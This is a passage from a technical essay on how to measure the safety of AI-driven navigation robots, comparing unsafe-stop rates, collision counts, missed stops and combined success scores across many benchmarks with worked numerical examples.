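Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each person had placed the same number of labels at random. pₑ is 0.035² + 0.965² = 0.932, so κ is about 0.56, which is mediocre. The evaluator can then ask the labellers to settle the disputed points, or compute the unsafe-stop rate under both sets of labels. If the choice of labeller changes which of two robots scores better, the comparison is too unreliable to use.

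### The robot's outline and a margin

A robot's centre can be on the pavement while a wheel hangs over the kerb, so the test has to use its whole outline. For a roughly round robot of radius r, with a safety margin m, a stop is unsafe if:

d < r + m

where d is the distance from the robot's centre to the nearest edge of a hazard zone, and is zero inside the zone. Take a delivery robot with a radius of 0.3 m that stops with its centre 0.5 m from the kerb. With no margin the stop is safe, and with a margin of 0.4 m it is unsafe.

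Published distance thresholds vary. In *DOZE* (2024), a dataset for finding objects among moving people, the robot has a radius of 0.18 m and a collision means being within 0.2 m of a person. A definition has to state where the distance is measured from, because 0.2 m leaves 2 cm of clearance if measured from this robot's centre and 20 cm if measured from its edge. *IndustryNav* (2025), which tests robots in simulated industrial sites, records a warning if at least 0.5% of the relevant pixels ahead are within the length of the robot's next forward move plus 0.4 m.

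Some evaluators allow a tolerance instead. *SAGE* (2026), which predicts paths through road works, lets up to 20% of a path lie in the restricted area before the path fails. A stopping metric could similarly ignore a small overlap between the robot's outline and the zone. That seems hard to defend next to a railway, but reasonable where the boundary on the map is uncertain by half a metre.

A margin smaller than the error in the robot's recorded position means little. Evaluators could also easily choose the margin that makes a particular system look best after seeing the results. Fixing the margin before the test and reporting the unsafe-stopping rate at two values, such as 0 and 0.4 m, would solve most of these problems.

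### Recording why the run ended

A robot can end up in a hazard zone without its model choosing to stop there. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, a run ended when the model issued STOP, used up 500 actions or reached 2,400 seconds. Physical robots can also get blocked, break down, or halt because an operator steps in. The fix depends on the cause. A model that chooses to stop in a junction needs better judgement, while a robot that breaks down there may need a better motor.

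*Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) shows that a single failure count can hide unsafe stops. It sorted 2,015 failures by how they came about. In 1,441 of them, the language model produced no usable program, the program contained an error, or the system timed out, and many of these robots never moved. In another 366, the robot reached the right area but faced the wrong way. In the remaining 208, the robot stopped before the goal. Of these, 56 ended within 5 cm of the obstacle in the task, including 49 touching it. These 56 cases are the first to look at for safety, but they make up less than 3% of the failures.

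The recorded reason a run ended can be misleading. In one GPT-6-Astra run, the robot made eight forward moves that left the camera image unchanged, and it later used up its 500 actions 35.4 m from the goal. The log lists the step limit as the cause, but the robot may have been pushing against something. Dai and colleagues point out that identical images do not prove a collision. It is safer to record both the event that formally ended the run and any earlier sign that the robot could not move.

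A robot sometimes stops without the model selecting the stop or its location. When Ding and colleagues flew a drone with Uni-LaViRA, the flight controller made it hover whenever the model took more than 150 seconds to answer. The delay came from both the network and the model.

Step limits raise a more basic difficulty because the researcher's choice of limit partly determines where a robot stops. A simulated robot that reaches its 500th and final action in the middle of a road might have reached the far pavement with a limit of 510. Such runs are still relevant to safety, since real robots also have time limits and batteries, and a robot that is still wandering when its time runs out will be left wherever it is. Keeping these runs and reporting them separately lets readers decide how much weight to give them.

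### Calculating the rate

With zones, outline and causes settled, the calculation is short. Let uᵢ be 1 if run i ended with the robot in a hazard zone, and 0 otherwise. Over N runs:

unsafe-stop rate = (1/N) Σ uᵢ

Suppose a robot makes 200 runs with these results:

| How the run ended | Runs | Ended in a hazard zone | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot issued STOP | 150 | 12 | 8% |
| Step limit | 30 | 9 | 30% |
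| Blocked | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| All runs | 200 | 27 | 13.5% |

(The match with FireNav's 13.5% is a coincidence.)

The robot ended in a dangerous place in 13.5% of all runs, and in 8% of the runs where it chose to stop. An operator can use the 13.5% to estimate how often someone will have to fetch a robot out of a dangerous place. The 8% is a better measure of the model's judgement about where to stop, but a developer who published only that figure would leave out 15 of the 27 dangerous endings.

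The rate for chosen stops is also easy to improve without making the robot any safer. In 12 runs, the robot chose to stop in a hazard zone. If it had instead stayed in the same spot until the step limit ended the run, its rate for chosen stops would have fallen from 8% to zero (0 of 138), while the rate for all runs would have stayed at 13.5%. The rate for all runs should therefore be the headline figure, with the breakdown by cause next to it.

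Using all runs also has a weakness, because robots that never leave a safe starting point count as safe. If 50 runs in which the software crashed before the robot moved were added, the overall rate would drop from 13.5% to 10.8% (27 of 250), though the robot would be no safer on the street. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* keeps such runs in its totals and counts them as failures. Keeping them makes a success rate stricter but an unsafe-stop rate more lenient, so an evaluator should also report the unsafe-stop rate among runs in which the robot moved.

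Reporting the rate separately for successful and failed runs is also useful. Xu and colleagues include both kinds of run in their event counts, while Pham and colleagues report contact separately for each. A rate based only on successful runs would omit every run in which the robot got lost.

### Severity and time

The simple rate treats a robot with one wheel in a cycle lane and a robot on a railway line as equally bad. Li and colleagues make the same complaint about collision rates, which count every contact equally however severe it is. The obvious remedy is to give each unsafe stop a weight:

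weighted rate = (1/N) Σ wᵢ · uᵢ

where wᵢ depends on the type of zone, how far into it the robot is, and how long it stays.

Suppose that of the 27 unsafe stops above, 20 were in quiet side streets (weight 1), five in busy lanes (weight 3) and two on a level crossing (weight 10). The weighted total is 20 + 15 + 20 = 55, or 0.275 per run, and the two stops on the crossing contribute 36% of it. If the evaluator weights the level crossing at 100 instead, the total becomes 235 and those two stops contribute 85%. Either weight could be defended, and two stops are too few to support a score that depends on them so heavily. Publishing the counts for each type of zone avoids this problem because readers can apply their own weights.

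The robot's depth inside a zone is easier to measure. *LaViPlan* (2025), which plans paths for vehicles, uses the length of a path's intrusion into an obstacle as a rough measure of severity. For a stop, the equivalent would be the distance from the robot to the nearest safe ground. A robot 20 cm off the kerb and one in the middle lane would then get different scores. Depth is only a proxy for severity, though, since the first 20 cm of a railway line can be as deadly as the middle.

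Time is harder to measure, because a simulator usually ends the run when the robot stops, which is when timing should begin. Several benchmarks measure duration during a run. *BioVLN* (2026), set in biomedical laboratories, measures whether a robot stays too close to something unsafe, rather than whether it comes too close for a moment. *VULCAN* (2026) adds up the risk that a team of robots accumulates in a burning building. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) defines the violation rate as the percentage of a path inside a hazard region.

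*Sentinel* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines time with closeness to a hazard. Its simulated city contains "sentinels", moving or rotating hazards that can catch a robot they see. When the robot fills more than 0.1% of a sentinel's view, a countdown starts at 15 and falls each second by 1,000 times the share of the view that the robot fills. A distant robot that fills 0.2% of the view loses two points a second and has about 7.5 seconds to get away, while a close one that fills 1% has less than two seconds. The countdown resets if the robot leaves the view. The rule shows how a score can treat a brief stop at a distance differently from a long one at close range, although it belongs to a game and does not describe traffic.

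For a robot that has ended its run, the relevant time is how long someone takes to remove it, which an evaluator can only assume. The robot that a train destroyed in Miami had been on the tracks for at least 15 minutes. If trains pass at random at an average of three an hour, the chance of at least one in 15 minutes is 1 − exp(−0.75), or 53%, compared with about 5% in one minute. These figures are rough because real trains follow timetables, but they suggest that an operator's response time can matter as much as the number of unsafe stops.

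### Comparison with stopping at random

Whether an unsafe-stop rate of 8% is low depends on how much of the route is dangerous. A robot that stopped at a random point on a route with no hazard zones would score 0%.

A simple baseline uses the path the robot actually took. If hᵢ of the nᵢ points on the path in run i are in hazard zones, a robot that stopped at a random point on that path would be in a hazard zone with probability hᵢ/nᵢ. The average over all runs is the chance rate:

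chance rate = (1/N) Σ hᵢ/nᵢ

On a Map2seq-style route with 40 nodes, four of them inside junctions, a robot that stopped at random would stop in a junction 10% of the time. A robot with 8% of its chosen stops in junctions is hardly doing better than that. If only one of the 40 nodes were inside a junction, the chance rate would be 2.5%, and the same robot would be stopping in junctions more than three times as often as chance. A robot could well do worse than chance, because instructions mention junctions and the landmarks beside them, and a robot that stops too early because it recognises something may tend to stop at corners.

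Sampling random points within the success tolerance around the goal would instead measure how dangerous the destinations are, and sampling them from the whole map would measure how dangerous the district is. The baseline should also cover the same runs as the rate it is compared with, so the 8% should be compared with a baseline from the 150 runs that ended with STOP, and the 13.5% with one from all 200.

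Few navigation papers include such a comparison, but one by Miki and colleagues does. They had several methods draw paths on 27 photographs and measured the share of each path's pixels that fell inside regions the researchers had marked by hand as safe. Their own system scored 99.1%. A straight line to the goal, which requires no understanding of the scene, scored 90%. Asking the vision-language model for the path's coordinates gave 67% or 71%, depending on the prompt. Without the straight-line result, a reader might have thought 71% was a reasonable start. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* builds the comparison into one of its safety scores by setting zero at the level of chance.

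### Goals inside a hazard zone

Some instructions lead the robot into a hazard zone. If a dataset places a goal inside a junction, a robot that follows the instruction perfectly will stop unsafely, while one that gets lost may stop somewhere safe. With many such goals, better navigators would look more dangerous for reasons unrelated to their judgement.

For ordinary delivery or guidance, it makes sense to check every goal against the hazard map before testing and to move or drop any that fall inside a hazard zone. Where that isn't possible, the evaluator can report those runs separately. Goals near a zone also need attention. *WorldMAP* (2026) gives the example "Approach the zebra crossing and stop at the curb before entering the crosswalk." The evaluator can exclude the crossing from the area that counts as arrival, just as *I2O2I-Nav* accepts only certain positions after an exit.

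Some tasks require a robot to stop somewhere that would otherwise count as unsafe. FireNav's benchmark includes trapped people, and a rescue robot may have to stop close to flames to reach them. In one route of the household benchmark, the destination is a person, so a large safety margin around people would make every correct arrival unsafe. The evaluator has to decide which hazards the task justifies. Reaching a trapped person can justify standing near a fire, but the robot still shouldn't block the exit.

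### Missed stops

A robot can also be dangerous because it fails to stop. If it crosses a railway line without halting and finishes its run on the far pavement, its final position is safe, so the error is not counted in the unsafe-stop rate. Such missed stops need a separate count. The two errors can occur independently, since a robot may also halt correctly at every kerb and then end its run in a bus lane.

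Uni-LaViRA uses "missed STOP" differently, to describe a robot that reached its goal and kept going. Those 172 trials are navigation failures, and they are not evidence that the robot passed a hazard where it should have stopped.

Driving research has better-developed measures. *Argus* records a violation if a car enters the area controlled by a stop signal and its speed stays above the 0.1 threshold throughout. *Planning-aligned Token Compression for Long-Context Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures how often a car stops completely when required, how often it only slows and rolls through, how far from the stop line it stops, and whether it sets off again afterwards. The paper argues that the usual measure, average distance from a reference path, ranks such cases wrongly, because a car that rolls through can stay very close to the path and score better than one that stops properly but slightly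 late.

For an instruction-following robot, the corresponding rate is:

missed-stop rate = required halts that the robot missed / all required halts

The denominator is the number of places where the robot had to halt, since one run can include several. If the 200 runs in the example contained 600 crossings that required a halt, and the robot failed to halt at 30 of them, its missed-stop rate would be 5%. This rate should not be added to the 13.5% of runs that ended in a hazard zone, because that figure is a percentage of runs, not of required halts.

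The metric also has to count interventions. When Miki and colleagues tested a robot on a hike around a Swiss lake, the operator halted it as it approached the water's edge. The robot ended up on dry ground, so a score based only on its final position would show no problem. It is unknown whether the robot would have stopped by itself. The fairest record is probably a missed stop, with a note that a person intervened.

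A robot can avoid missed stops entirely by halting all the time, so a metric that counts missed stops must also count unnecessary halts. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) tested a rule that halts a robot according to a pedestrian's sideways distance, using recorded positions of real pedestrians to exclude camera errors. The rule missed none of the 73,026 dangerous moments, but only 5.6% to 31.9% of its halts were necessary, about the share expected if the pedestrians had been scattered at random. It also kept robots standing still with nobody nearby for 22% to 52% of the time.

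## The case for scoring the whole route

A robot's final position doesn't show whether it missed a stop or hit something on the way. A delivery robot can knock over a cyclist and then stop safely outside the right shop. On the whole-route view, neither the arrival nor the safe stop undoes the harm, so an evaluator has to check every step of the run. Xu and colleagues score arrival and safety separately for this reason, using a simulated city that keeps moving while the model computes.

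The usual tool is an event log. During a run, the simulator checks the robot's position and contacts against a list of rules and records an entry whenever one of them applies. A useful entry gives the time, the place, the kind of event and what the robot was doing. Researchers calculate their scores from the log afterwards, so they can rescore a run under a different definition without repeating it.

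### Events, steps and affected runs

The definition of a safety score can affect the result more than the choice of robot does. Suppose two robots each make ten runs of 50 steps. Robot A gets stuck in one run and pushes against a wall for 30 steps in a row. Robot B bumps into one pedestrian in each of six runs, for a single step each time.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Collision events | 1 | 6 |
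| Steps in collision | 30 of 500 (6%) | 6 of 500 (1.2%) |
| Runs with a collision | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

A looks five times as dangerous as B if we count collision steps, but B looks six times as dangerous as A if we count events or affected runs. Counting affected runs shows how likely a delivery is to pass without incident, but gives a run with one bump the same weight as a run with forty. Counting steps roughly measures time spent in contact, but a single stuck robot can dominate the total. Counting events avoids both problems but needs a rule for when one event ends and the next begins. Pham and colleagues, for example, merge consecutive collision steps into one event.

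Papers use the name "collision rate" for several of these counts. In *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023), it is the average number of collisions per run. In *Human-Aware Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2024), it is the share of runs with at least one collision, and a separate "total collision rate" measures how often collisions happen overall. *HA-VLN 2.0* (2025) keeps both metrics and counts a run as a success only if it is also free of collisions, so its "success rate" is stricter than usual. *AdaVLN* (2024) measures the share of navigation time the robot spends in contact with something.

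Papers can define the same term differently even when one cites the other for it. Lin and colleagues define the collision rate in their VLNVerse simulator as the frequency of collisions within a run. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite them for the term but use it to mean the share of runs with a collision. Their system, *TANGO*, steers a humanoid robot through cluttered rooms, and it had a collision in 9.9% of simulated runs. For the physical robot, they instead report the average number of collisions per trial, which was 0.73 in cluttered rooms. They note that the two measures differ, but a reader who skims the tables could easily confuse them.

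Distance also matters, because counting collisions per run makes a robot that gets stuck early look safer than it is. Xu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to navigate their city and compared it with the same model before training. Training cut collisions per run from 9.16 to 1.59, a factor of 5.8, and collisions per 100 m of progress from 17.8 to 2.0, a factor of 8.9. The untrained model reached its destination in only a quarter of runs and covered less ground, so it had fewer chances to hit anything.

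### A city that does not wait

The main test by Xu and colleagues uses 36 routes on five city maps, with each route run at three levels of crowding. Eight models made 864 runs in total. At each decision, the model receives a camera image with seven marked points, along with the distance and direction to the next stage of the route, and picks one of 16 actions (moves, turns or short waits). The robot does not follow written directions and has no STOP action. The run ends automatically when the robot reaches the destination.

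The simulator logs three kinds of event:

- collisions with people, objects, buildings and vehicles
- contact with surface hazards, namely trip hazards, oil and water
- traffic violations, meaning that the robot enters the road away from a marked crossing, or enters a crossing without a WALK signal

A violation also has a consequence, because the simulator places a vehicle a few metres up the road and the vehicle keeps driving if the robot enters its path.

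The safe success rate combines this log with arrival:

safe success rate = runs that reach the destination with no logged event / all runs

Across all three levels of crowding, the robots reached their destination in 94.4% of runs, but the safe success rate was 0.7%, or six runs out of 864. Two of those six were by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Sonnet 5.

The rule is very strict. One step in a puddle fails a run, as a car crash would, even though water in this simulator has no effect on how the robot moves. The robots touched an average of 1.8 surface hazards per run. If these contacts fell at random, only about one run in six would have had none (exp(−1.8) ≈ 0.17), so most runs would have failed even if the robots had never collided with anything. The 0.7% figure measures how often a run had no violations at all, and is weak evidence of how often anyone would have been hurt.

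The collision counts show more clearly how slow model responses become dangerous. The robot takes a picture, sends it to the model and stands still until the whole answer arrives. Pedestrians can walk into it while it waits. It then acts on an old picture, and may move into a space that someone has entered since the picture was taken.

Both effects appear in the results for the most crowded streets. Of the 40.7 collisions in an average run, 34.3 happened while the model was computing. Collisions during the robot's own actions also rose, from 3.3 per run when the city was paused during the model's computation to 6.4 when it kept moving. The robots made more decisions in the moving city, but the number of these collisions per decision still rose by about 50%.

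Tests in a frozen city can miss large differences in how often models' robots collide with things. In the frozen version, Grok 4.6 had 2.7 collisions per run, slightly fewer than Claude Fable 5.1 with 3.3. In the moving version, Grok had 78.4 and Fable had 18.9. Grok took an average of 38.2 seconds to answer and Fable 5.8 seconds. Multiplied by their average number of decisions, that comes to about 43 minutes of waiting per run for Grok and five and a half for Fable. During those waits, something touched Grok's robot about every 36 seconds and Fable's about every 24. Grok's robot had more collisions because it stood in the crowd for about eight times as long.

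More reasoning can therefore make a robot's movements safer and its runs more dangerous. Claude Sonnet 5 made 36 runs on the most crowded streets at each of three reasoning settings:

| | Low | High (default) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 3.5 | 5.2 | 24.2 |
| Collisions per run during actions | 24.3 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| Collisions per run while thinking | 13.9 | 12.0 | 44.7 |
| Runs that a vehicle collision ended | 5 | 5 | 1 |

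The default setting has the fewest total collisions, while the maximum setting has the fewest during actions and the fewest vehicle collisions. With only 36 runs per setting, the difference between five vehicle collisions and one could be chance. Across all eight models, raising the setting from the default to the highest level increased collisions during thinking from 34.3 to 56.1 per run but reduced collisions during actions only from 6.4 to 5.9.

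The counts of this kind of contact are probably too high, because the simulated pedestrians follow scripts, whereas most people on a real pavement would walk round a stationary robot. But a robot that freezes for 38 seconds halfway across a road is in danger even if every pedestrian avoids it.

### Blocked moves and near misses in a warehouse

*IndustryNav* also tests navigation, in 24 simulated warehouses with moving forklifts, workers and other robots. The robot receives the coordinates of its goal instead of written directions. Each warehouse has four tasks, and a run succeeds if the robot finishes within 2 m of the goal.

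The simulator's log contains no list of collisions, so the evaluators infer them from movement. If a robot should move forward 1.5 m and covers less than 95% of that distance, the move counts as a collision. With Cᵢ such moves among the Fᵢ forward moves in run i, the collision ratio is:

collision ratio = (1/N) Σ Cᵢ / Fᵢ

The warning ratio has the same form. It is the share of images in which the depth camera detects something too close for the robot's next move, averaged over runs. It therefore includes near misses, which a rule that counts only contact leaves out.

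| | Reached the goal | Collision ratio | Warning ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.4% | 4.9% | 13.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.0% | 4.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.8% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.8% | 46.6% | 52.4% |
| A* (a conventional route planner with an overhead view) | 100% | 5.5% | 10.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 reached the goal about equally often, but Sonnet's collision ratio was twelve times as high. In one run, Sonnet pushed along a storage rack until 95% of its forward moves counted as collisions. The planner reached every goal whether or not the forklifts and workers were moving, so its arrival score was the same in both conditions, but its warning ratio was 0.3% when they stood still and 10.0% when they moved.

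Inferring collisions from movement has several weaknesses. A blocked move looks the same whether the obstacle is a shelf or a worker. Only forward moves count, so a forklift that hits a turning robot does not affect the collision ratio. The warehouse also freezes between the robot's actions, which removes the collisions that dominated the results of Xu and colleagues.

The score averages the share of blocked moves in each run, so a run with one blocked move out of two counts as much as a run with thirty out of sixty. This matters for a robot that hardly moves forward. In one task, GPT-5 Mini spent 91% of its actions turning.

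The warning ratio can mislead in a similar way. Without memory of its earlier steps, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached only 9.4% of goals, but its warning ratio was 9.5%, lower than the 13.6% it had with memory. *IndustryNav* attributes the lower ratio to how little the robot moved forward rather than to safer navigation.

### Harm at any step in a household task

In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) count a run as harmful if the dangerous condition held at any step, even if the model stopped or refused afterwards. This is an exact statement of the principle behind the whole-route view, although the study did not test navigation. Its robot is an arm fixed at a table that carries out household instructions such as "Close the microwave."

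The test has 103 scenes. In 91 of them, carrying out the instruction would cause harm, for instance because a kitten sits in the path of the microwave door. The other 12 are safe versions of similar tasks. Twelve general-purpose models controlled the robot arm through simple commands such as "pick" and "place", and eight specialised models turned camera images directly into arm movements.

The microwave's closing door can hit the kitten and knock it clear within a single simulation step. A check at the end of the step would find the door closed and no contact, so the simulator tests for contact about 25 times within each step. A street simulator that compares positions only after each move could miss a glancing collision in the same way.

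Chang and colleagues divide runs without harm into safe refusals and failures, so that models that do nothing or lack the skill don't pass as safe. A run is a safe refusal only if the model declines because of the danger. If it declines because it cannot find or reach the object, or simply fails, the run counts as a failure. The specialised models cannot refuse in words, so for them the nearest equivalent is inaction, meaning that the gripper stays within 3 cm of its starting point and touches nothing. The 12 safe scenes show whether a model can do such tasks at all.

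| | Caused harm | Refused or stayed still | Failed | Completed safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 23.8% | 72.2% | 4.0% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2.9% | 3.3% | 93.8% | 8.3% |
| OpenVLA (specialised) | 1.1% | 4.4% | 94.5% | 0% |

OpenVLA has the lowest harm rate of the three models, but it completed none of the safe tasks. When the researchers trained π0.5, another specialised model, on harmless examples, its completion of safe tasks rose from 19.4% to 38.9%. Its harm rate also rose, from 19.0% to 34.6%, because much of its earlier safety had come from being unable to complete tasks.

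The test measures harm by the arrangement of objects because its simulator doesn't model heat, fire or breakage. Human annotators watched 100 of the runs and agreed with the simulator's result on 98. A bigger difference from navigation is that the dangerous tasks have no safe solution, so refusing is the right answer. A street route usually has a safe solution, so a delivery robot that refuses to leave the depot has failed.

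### What a route score misses, and what a stop score misses

Route scores depend heavily on the simulator's rules. In the log kept by Xu and colleagues, one long contact can add many collisions, because the counter can rise again immediately. Contacts with surface hazards can instead be missed, because the simulator checks for them only at the end of each action. A robot can cross a puddle in one 4 m move without leaving an entry, while a robot that covers the same ground in 1 m moves may well end one of them in the puddle. The models chose shorter moves in the moving city than in the frozen one, so the timing of the check may explain some of the rise in their hazard contacts, from 1.35 per run in the frozen city to 1.79 in the moving one.

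A total collision count can also hide serious collisions among many trivial touches. On the most crowded streets, every run that failed to reach its destination ended in a vehicle collision. This happened in 25 of 288 runs in the frozen city and 17 in the moving one. Total collisions rose twelvefold in the moving city, while vehicle collisions, the worst kind, fell by about a third, though that fall could be chance. Despite its faults, the arrival score was the only headline figure that tracked vehicle collisions.

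A dangerous final stop would be just as easy to miss. If a robot collided 40 times and then stopped on a railway line, counting the stop as one more event would raise the total by 2.5%. The safe success rate would not change, because the run had already failed.

Supporters of whole-route scoring can reply that most of this problem arises when researchers add up the log entries. The log records vehicle collisions separately from brushes with pedestrians, so reporting the counts by type shows both. A stop score depends on debatable choices too, such as where to draw the edges of the hazard zones, and it omits what happened before the end of the run wherever those edges are drawn. In the moving city, the unsafe-stop rate would presumably have counted the 17 robots that a vehicle hit, since they ended their runs in the road. If the destinations were safe places to stand, it would have counted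 the other 271 as safe, although nearly all of them had logged at least one event on the way.

Two hypothetical routes show why a safety score should cover both how the robot travels and where it stops. On the first, a robot crosses a road away from the marked crossing, clips a cyclist, and stops on the pavement outside the right shop. On the second, the robot waits for the WALK signal and enters the crossing without hitting anything. Halfway across, it mistakes a shopfront for its goal and issues STOP.

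| | First route | Second route |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the log | One traffic violation, one collision | None |
| Place where the robot stopped | Pavement | Traffic lane |
| Verdict of a route score | Unsafe | Safe |
| Verdict of a stop score | Safe | Unsafe |

The second log stays empty because the robot entered the crossing legally. The rules Xu and colleagues use allow a robot that enters on WALK to finish crossing after the signal changes, but they don't cover a robot that never finishes.

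In principle, a route score could include the final stop, since the last step is part of the route. The evaluator would have to check the robot's last position against the hazard zones and keep simulating traffic for a few minutes after STOP. None of the three tests continues its simulation after the run ends. With even one more minute of traffic, the test might well have recorded a collision between the second robot and a vehicle.

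## Whether to merge arrival and danger into one score

An evaluator who records arrivals, unsafe stops and events along the route has several numbers for each system and must decide whether to combine them. A company buying delivery robots will eventually have to rank the candidates, and a single published score ranks them openly. It also prevents a lab from advertising its success rate while reporting unsafe stops only in an appendix.

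The objection to a single score is that it can hide a serious fault. Bench2Drive, a benchmark for self-driving cars, has a "driving score" that multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. By the formula in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), a car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes its route scores 50, the same as a car that drives half the route without an infraction and goes no further. Bench2Drive also reports the share of routes completed without any infraction, but neither car's route would count, so that measure doesn't distinguish them either.

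### Four outcomes

Whatever the evaluator counts as unsafe (an unsafe stop, a collision, or either), each run has one of four outcomes:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | Safe success (a) | Unsafe success (b) |
| Did not reach the goal | Safe failure (c) | Unsafe failure (d) |

If the letters stand for numbers of runs, and N is their total, the common scores are:

- success rate = (a + b) / N
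- unsafe rate = (b + d) / N
- safe success rate = a / N
- unsafe success rate = b / N
- unsafe share of successes = b / (a + b)

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the first four of these for robot arms. ForesightSafety-VLA, another robot-arm benchmark, also sorts runs by the four outcomes. Pham and colleagues report the unsafe share of successes for indoor navigation, counting any contact as unsafe. OmniNav had the highest success rate of the six systems they tested, at 67.5%, but 56.8% of its successes included contact. Its safe success rate was therefore about 29%, the fourth highest of the six. The unsafe share of successes is a conditional score because it leaves out every failed run.

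Suppose an evaluator tests two systems on the same 100 routes:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe successes | 62 | 60 |
| Unsafe successes | 18 | 2 |
| Safe failures | 18 | 36 |
| Unsafe failures | 2 | 2 |
| Success rate | 80% | 62% |
| Unsafe rate | 20% | 4% |
| Unsafe share of successes | 22.5% | 3.2% |

System A has two more safe successes than System B but also 16 more unsafe runs, so their ranking depends on how the evaluator merges the two counts.

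### Requiring safety for success

The simplest way to merge arrival and danger into one score is to count a run as a success only if the robot arrived safely. Berger, Winter and Flohr did this in *Dear LLaVA, Please Drive* (2026), which tested a wheeled robot that finds a described target, such as an injured person, and drives to it. A run succeeded if the robot identified the right target, finished within 0.8 m of the goal, and touched nothing on the way, even with a wheel. The robot met all three conditions in 23 of 35 runs (65.7%).

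Berger and colleagues also published totals for each condition. Taking arrival to mean finishing within 0.8 m of the goal, these totals are enough to work out the four outcomes:

| | Indoor delivery | Outdoor first aid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived without contact | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| Arrived after contact | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Did not arrive, no contact | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Did not arrive, contact | 4 | 2 | 6 |

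The 12 runs that failed the merged test failed in different ways. In four, the robot arrived after touching something, and in two it touched nothing but did not arrive. The contacts were minor touches by the wheels in narrow passages. The software also ended a run if it estimated the probability of a collision at above 0.5, so a robot that halted to avoid a crash would fail the merged test just as one that crashed would.

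*Embodied-Navigator* (2026) has a similar rule for trials on a physical robot. A trial fails if the safety operator has to press the emergency stop or take control, for instance because a collision is imminent. The tested system succeeded in 60% of trials. The other 40% could include emergency stops, timeouts and stops in the wrong place, but the success rate does not show how many of each.

Counting a task as a success only if it was also done safely at least stops an inactive robot from looking safe. In tests by Luo and colleagues, a model called GR00T had the lowest rate of hazards left behind at the end of a task (39.3%), but it completed only 10.6% of all tasks. Its safe success rate, which is their main measure, was 2.2%.

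On this measure A beats B by 62 to 60, and it would still do so if its other 38 runs had all ended on a railway line, because the measure counts safe successes and treats all other outcomes alike. The safe success rate that Xu and colleagues use for their simulated city has the same limitation.

Real systems can also differ widely in safe success without differing much in safety. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, tested nine models that control a robot arm in simulated kitchens. Their published rates give these outcomes for two of the models:

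| | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 44.2% | 23.1% |
| Unsafe success | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| Safe failure | 5.9% | 28.9% |
| Unsafe failure | 12.2% | 28.0% |
| All unsafe runs | 49.9% | 48.0% |

Xiaomi's model has nearly twice the other model's safe success rate because it completes more tasks. Both models are unsafe in about half their runs.

### A weighted sum

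A weighted sum can count every unsafe run. The simplest version subtracts a penalty w for each one:

score = successes − w × unsafe runs

| Penalty (w) | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 62 | A |
| 1 | 60 | 58 | A |
| 1.125 | 57.5 | 57.5 | Tie |
| 2 | 40 | 54 | B |

A has 18 more successes than B and 16 more unsafe runs, so the ranking changes when the penalty for an unsafe run, w, is 18/16, or 1.125. At that penalty, an unsafe success is worth 1 − 1.125 = −0.125. The two systems have the same number of unsafe failures, so those don't affect the ranking. B therefore wins if an unsafe success does, on balance, more than an eighth as much harm as a safe success does good. Most people would presumably think it does if "unsafe" meant stopping on a railway line, but perhaps not if it meant brushing a shelf with a wheel.

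Zhang, Braunl and colleagues (2024), in *SafeEmbodAI*, use a more complicated weighted score, the Mission Oriented Exploration Rate (MOER). They tested a simulated robot that had to find a red can while an attacker inserted misleading instructions. A trial could end in three ways: the robot completed the task, ran out of time without an accident, or was "interrupted", for instance by a collision from which nobody could safely retrieve it. The score is:

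MOER = (1/N) Σ (sⱼ / M) · tⱼ

Here sⱼ is the number of steps in trial j, and M is the average number of steps in trials that use all the available time. The factor tⱼ is M/sⱼ for a completed trial, 0.6 for a timeout and 0.3 for an interruption. A completed trial therefore contributes 1, a timeout contributes about 0.6, and an interruption contributes between 0 and about 0.3, more the later it happens.

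MOER gives a robot credit for exploring even if it never finds the can. If every trial timed out, the robot would score about 0.6. With obstacles present and no defence against the attacker, the robot completed none of its trials but still had a MOER of 0.12 to 0.25. A robot also gets more credit for crashing late than for crashing early.

The 2024 paper attributes the weights of 0.6 and 0.3 to "empirical tuning". Zhang, Kong and colleagues explain in a 2025 follow-up, *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, that they tuned the weights on pilot runs and did not derive them formally. They gave interruptions the lower weight because interruptions more often indicate a critical failure. They say that how to choose such values in a principled way is an open question.

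They also recalculated the results with nine pairs of weights, and found that the defended robot always outscored the undefended robot under the same type of attack. But the weights affect closer comparisons. With the original weights, the defended robot under a subtle attack scores 0.23, just above the undefended robot under an obvious attack, at 0.22. Raising the weight for interruptions from 0.3 to 0.4 reverses the order, with the defended robot at 0.25 and the undefended robot at 0.28. Across the nine pairs, each robot is ahead four times and they tie once.

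MOER has no category for unsafe success, so applying it to A and B requires another choice. Assume for simplicity that every trial that isn't completed lasts M steps. If unsafe successes count as completed, A wins:

- A: (80 + 18 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.914
- B: (62 + 36 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.842

If they count as interruptions instead, B wins:

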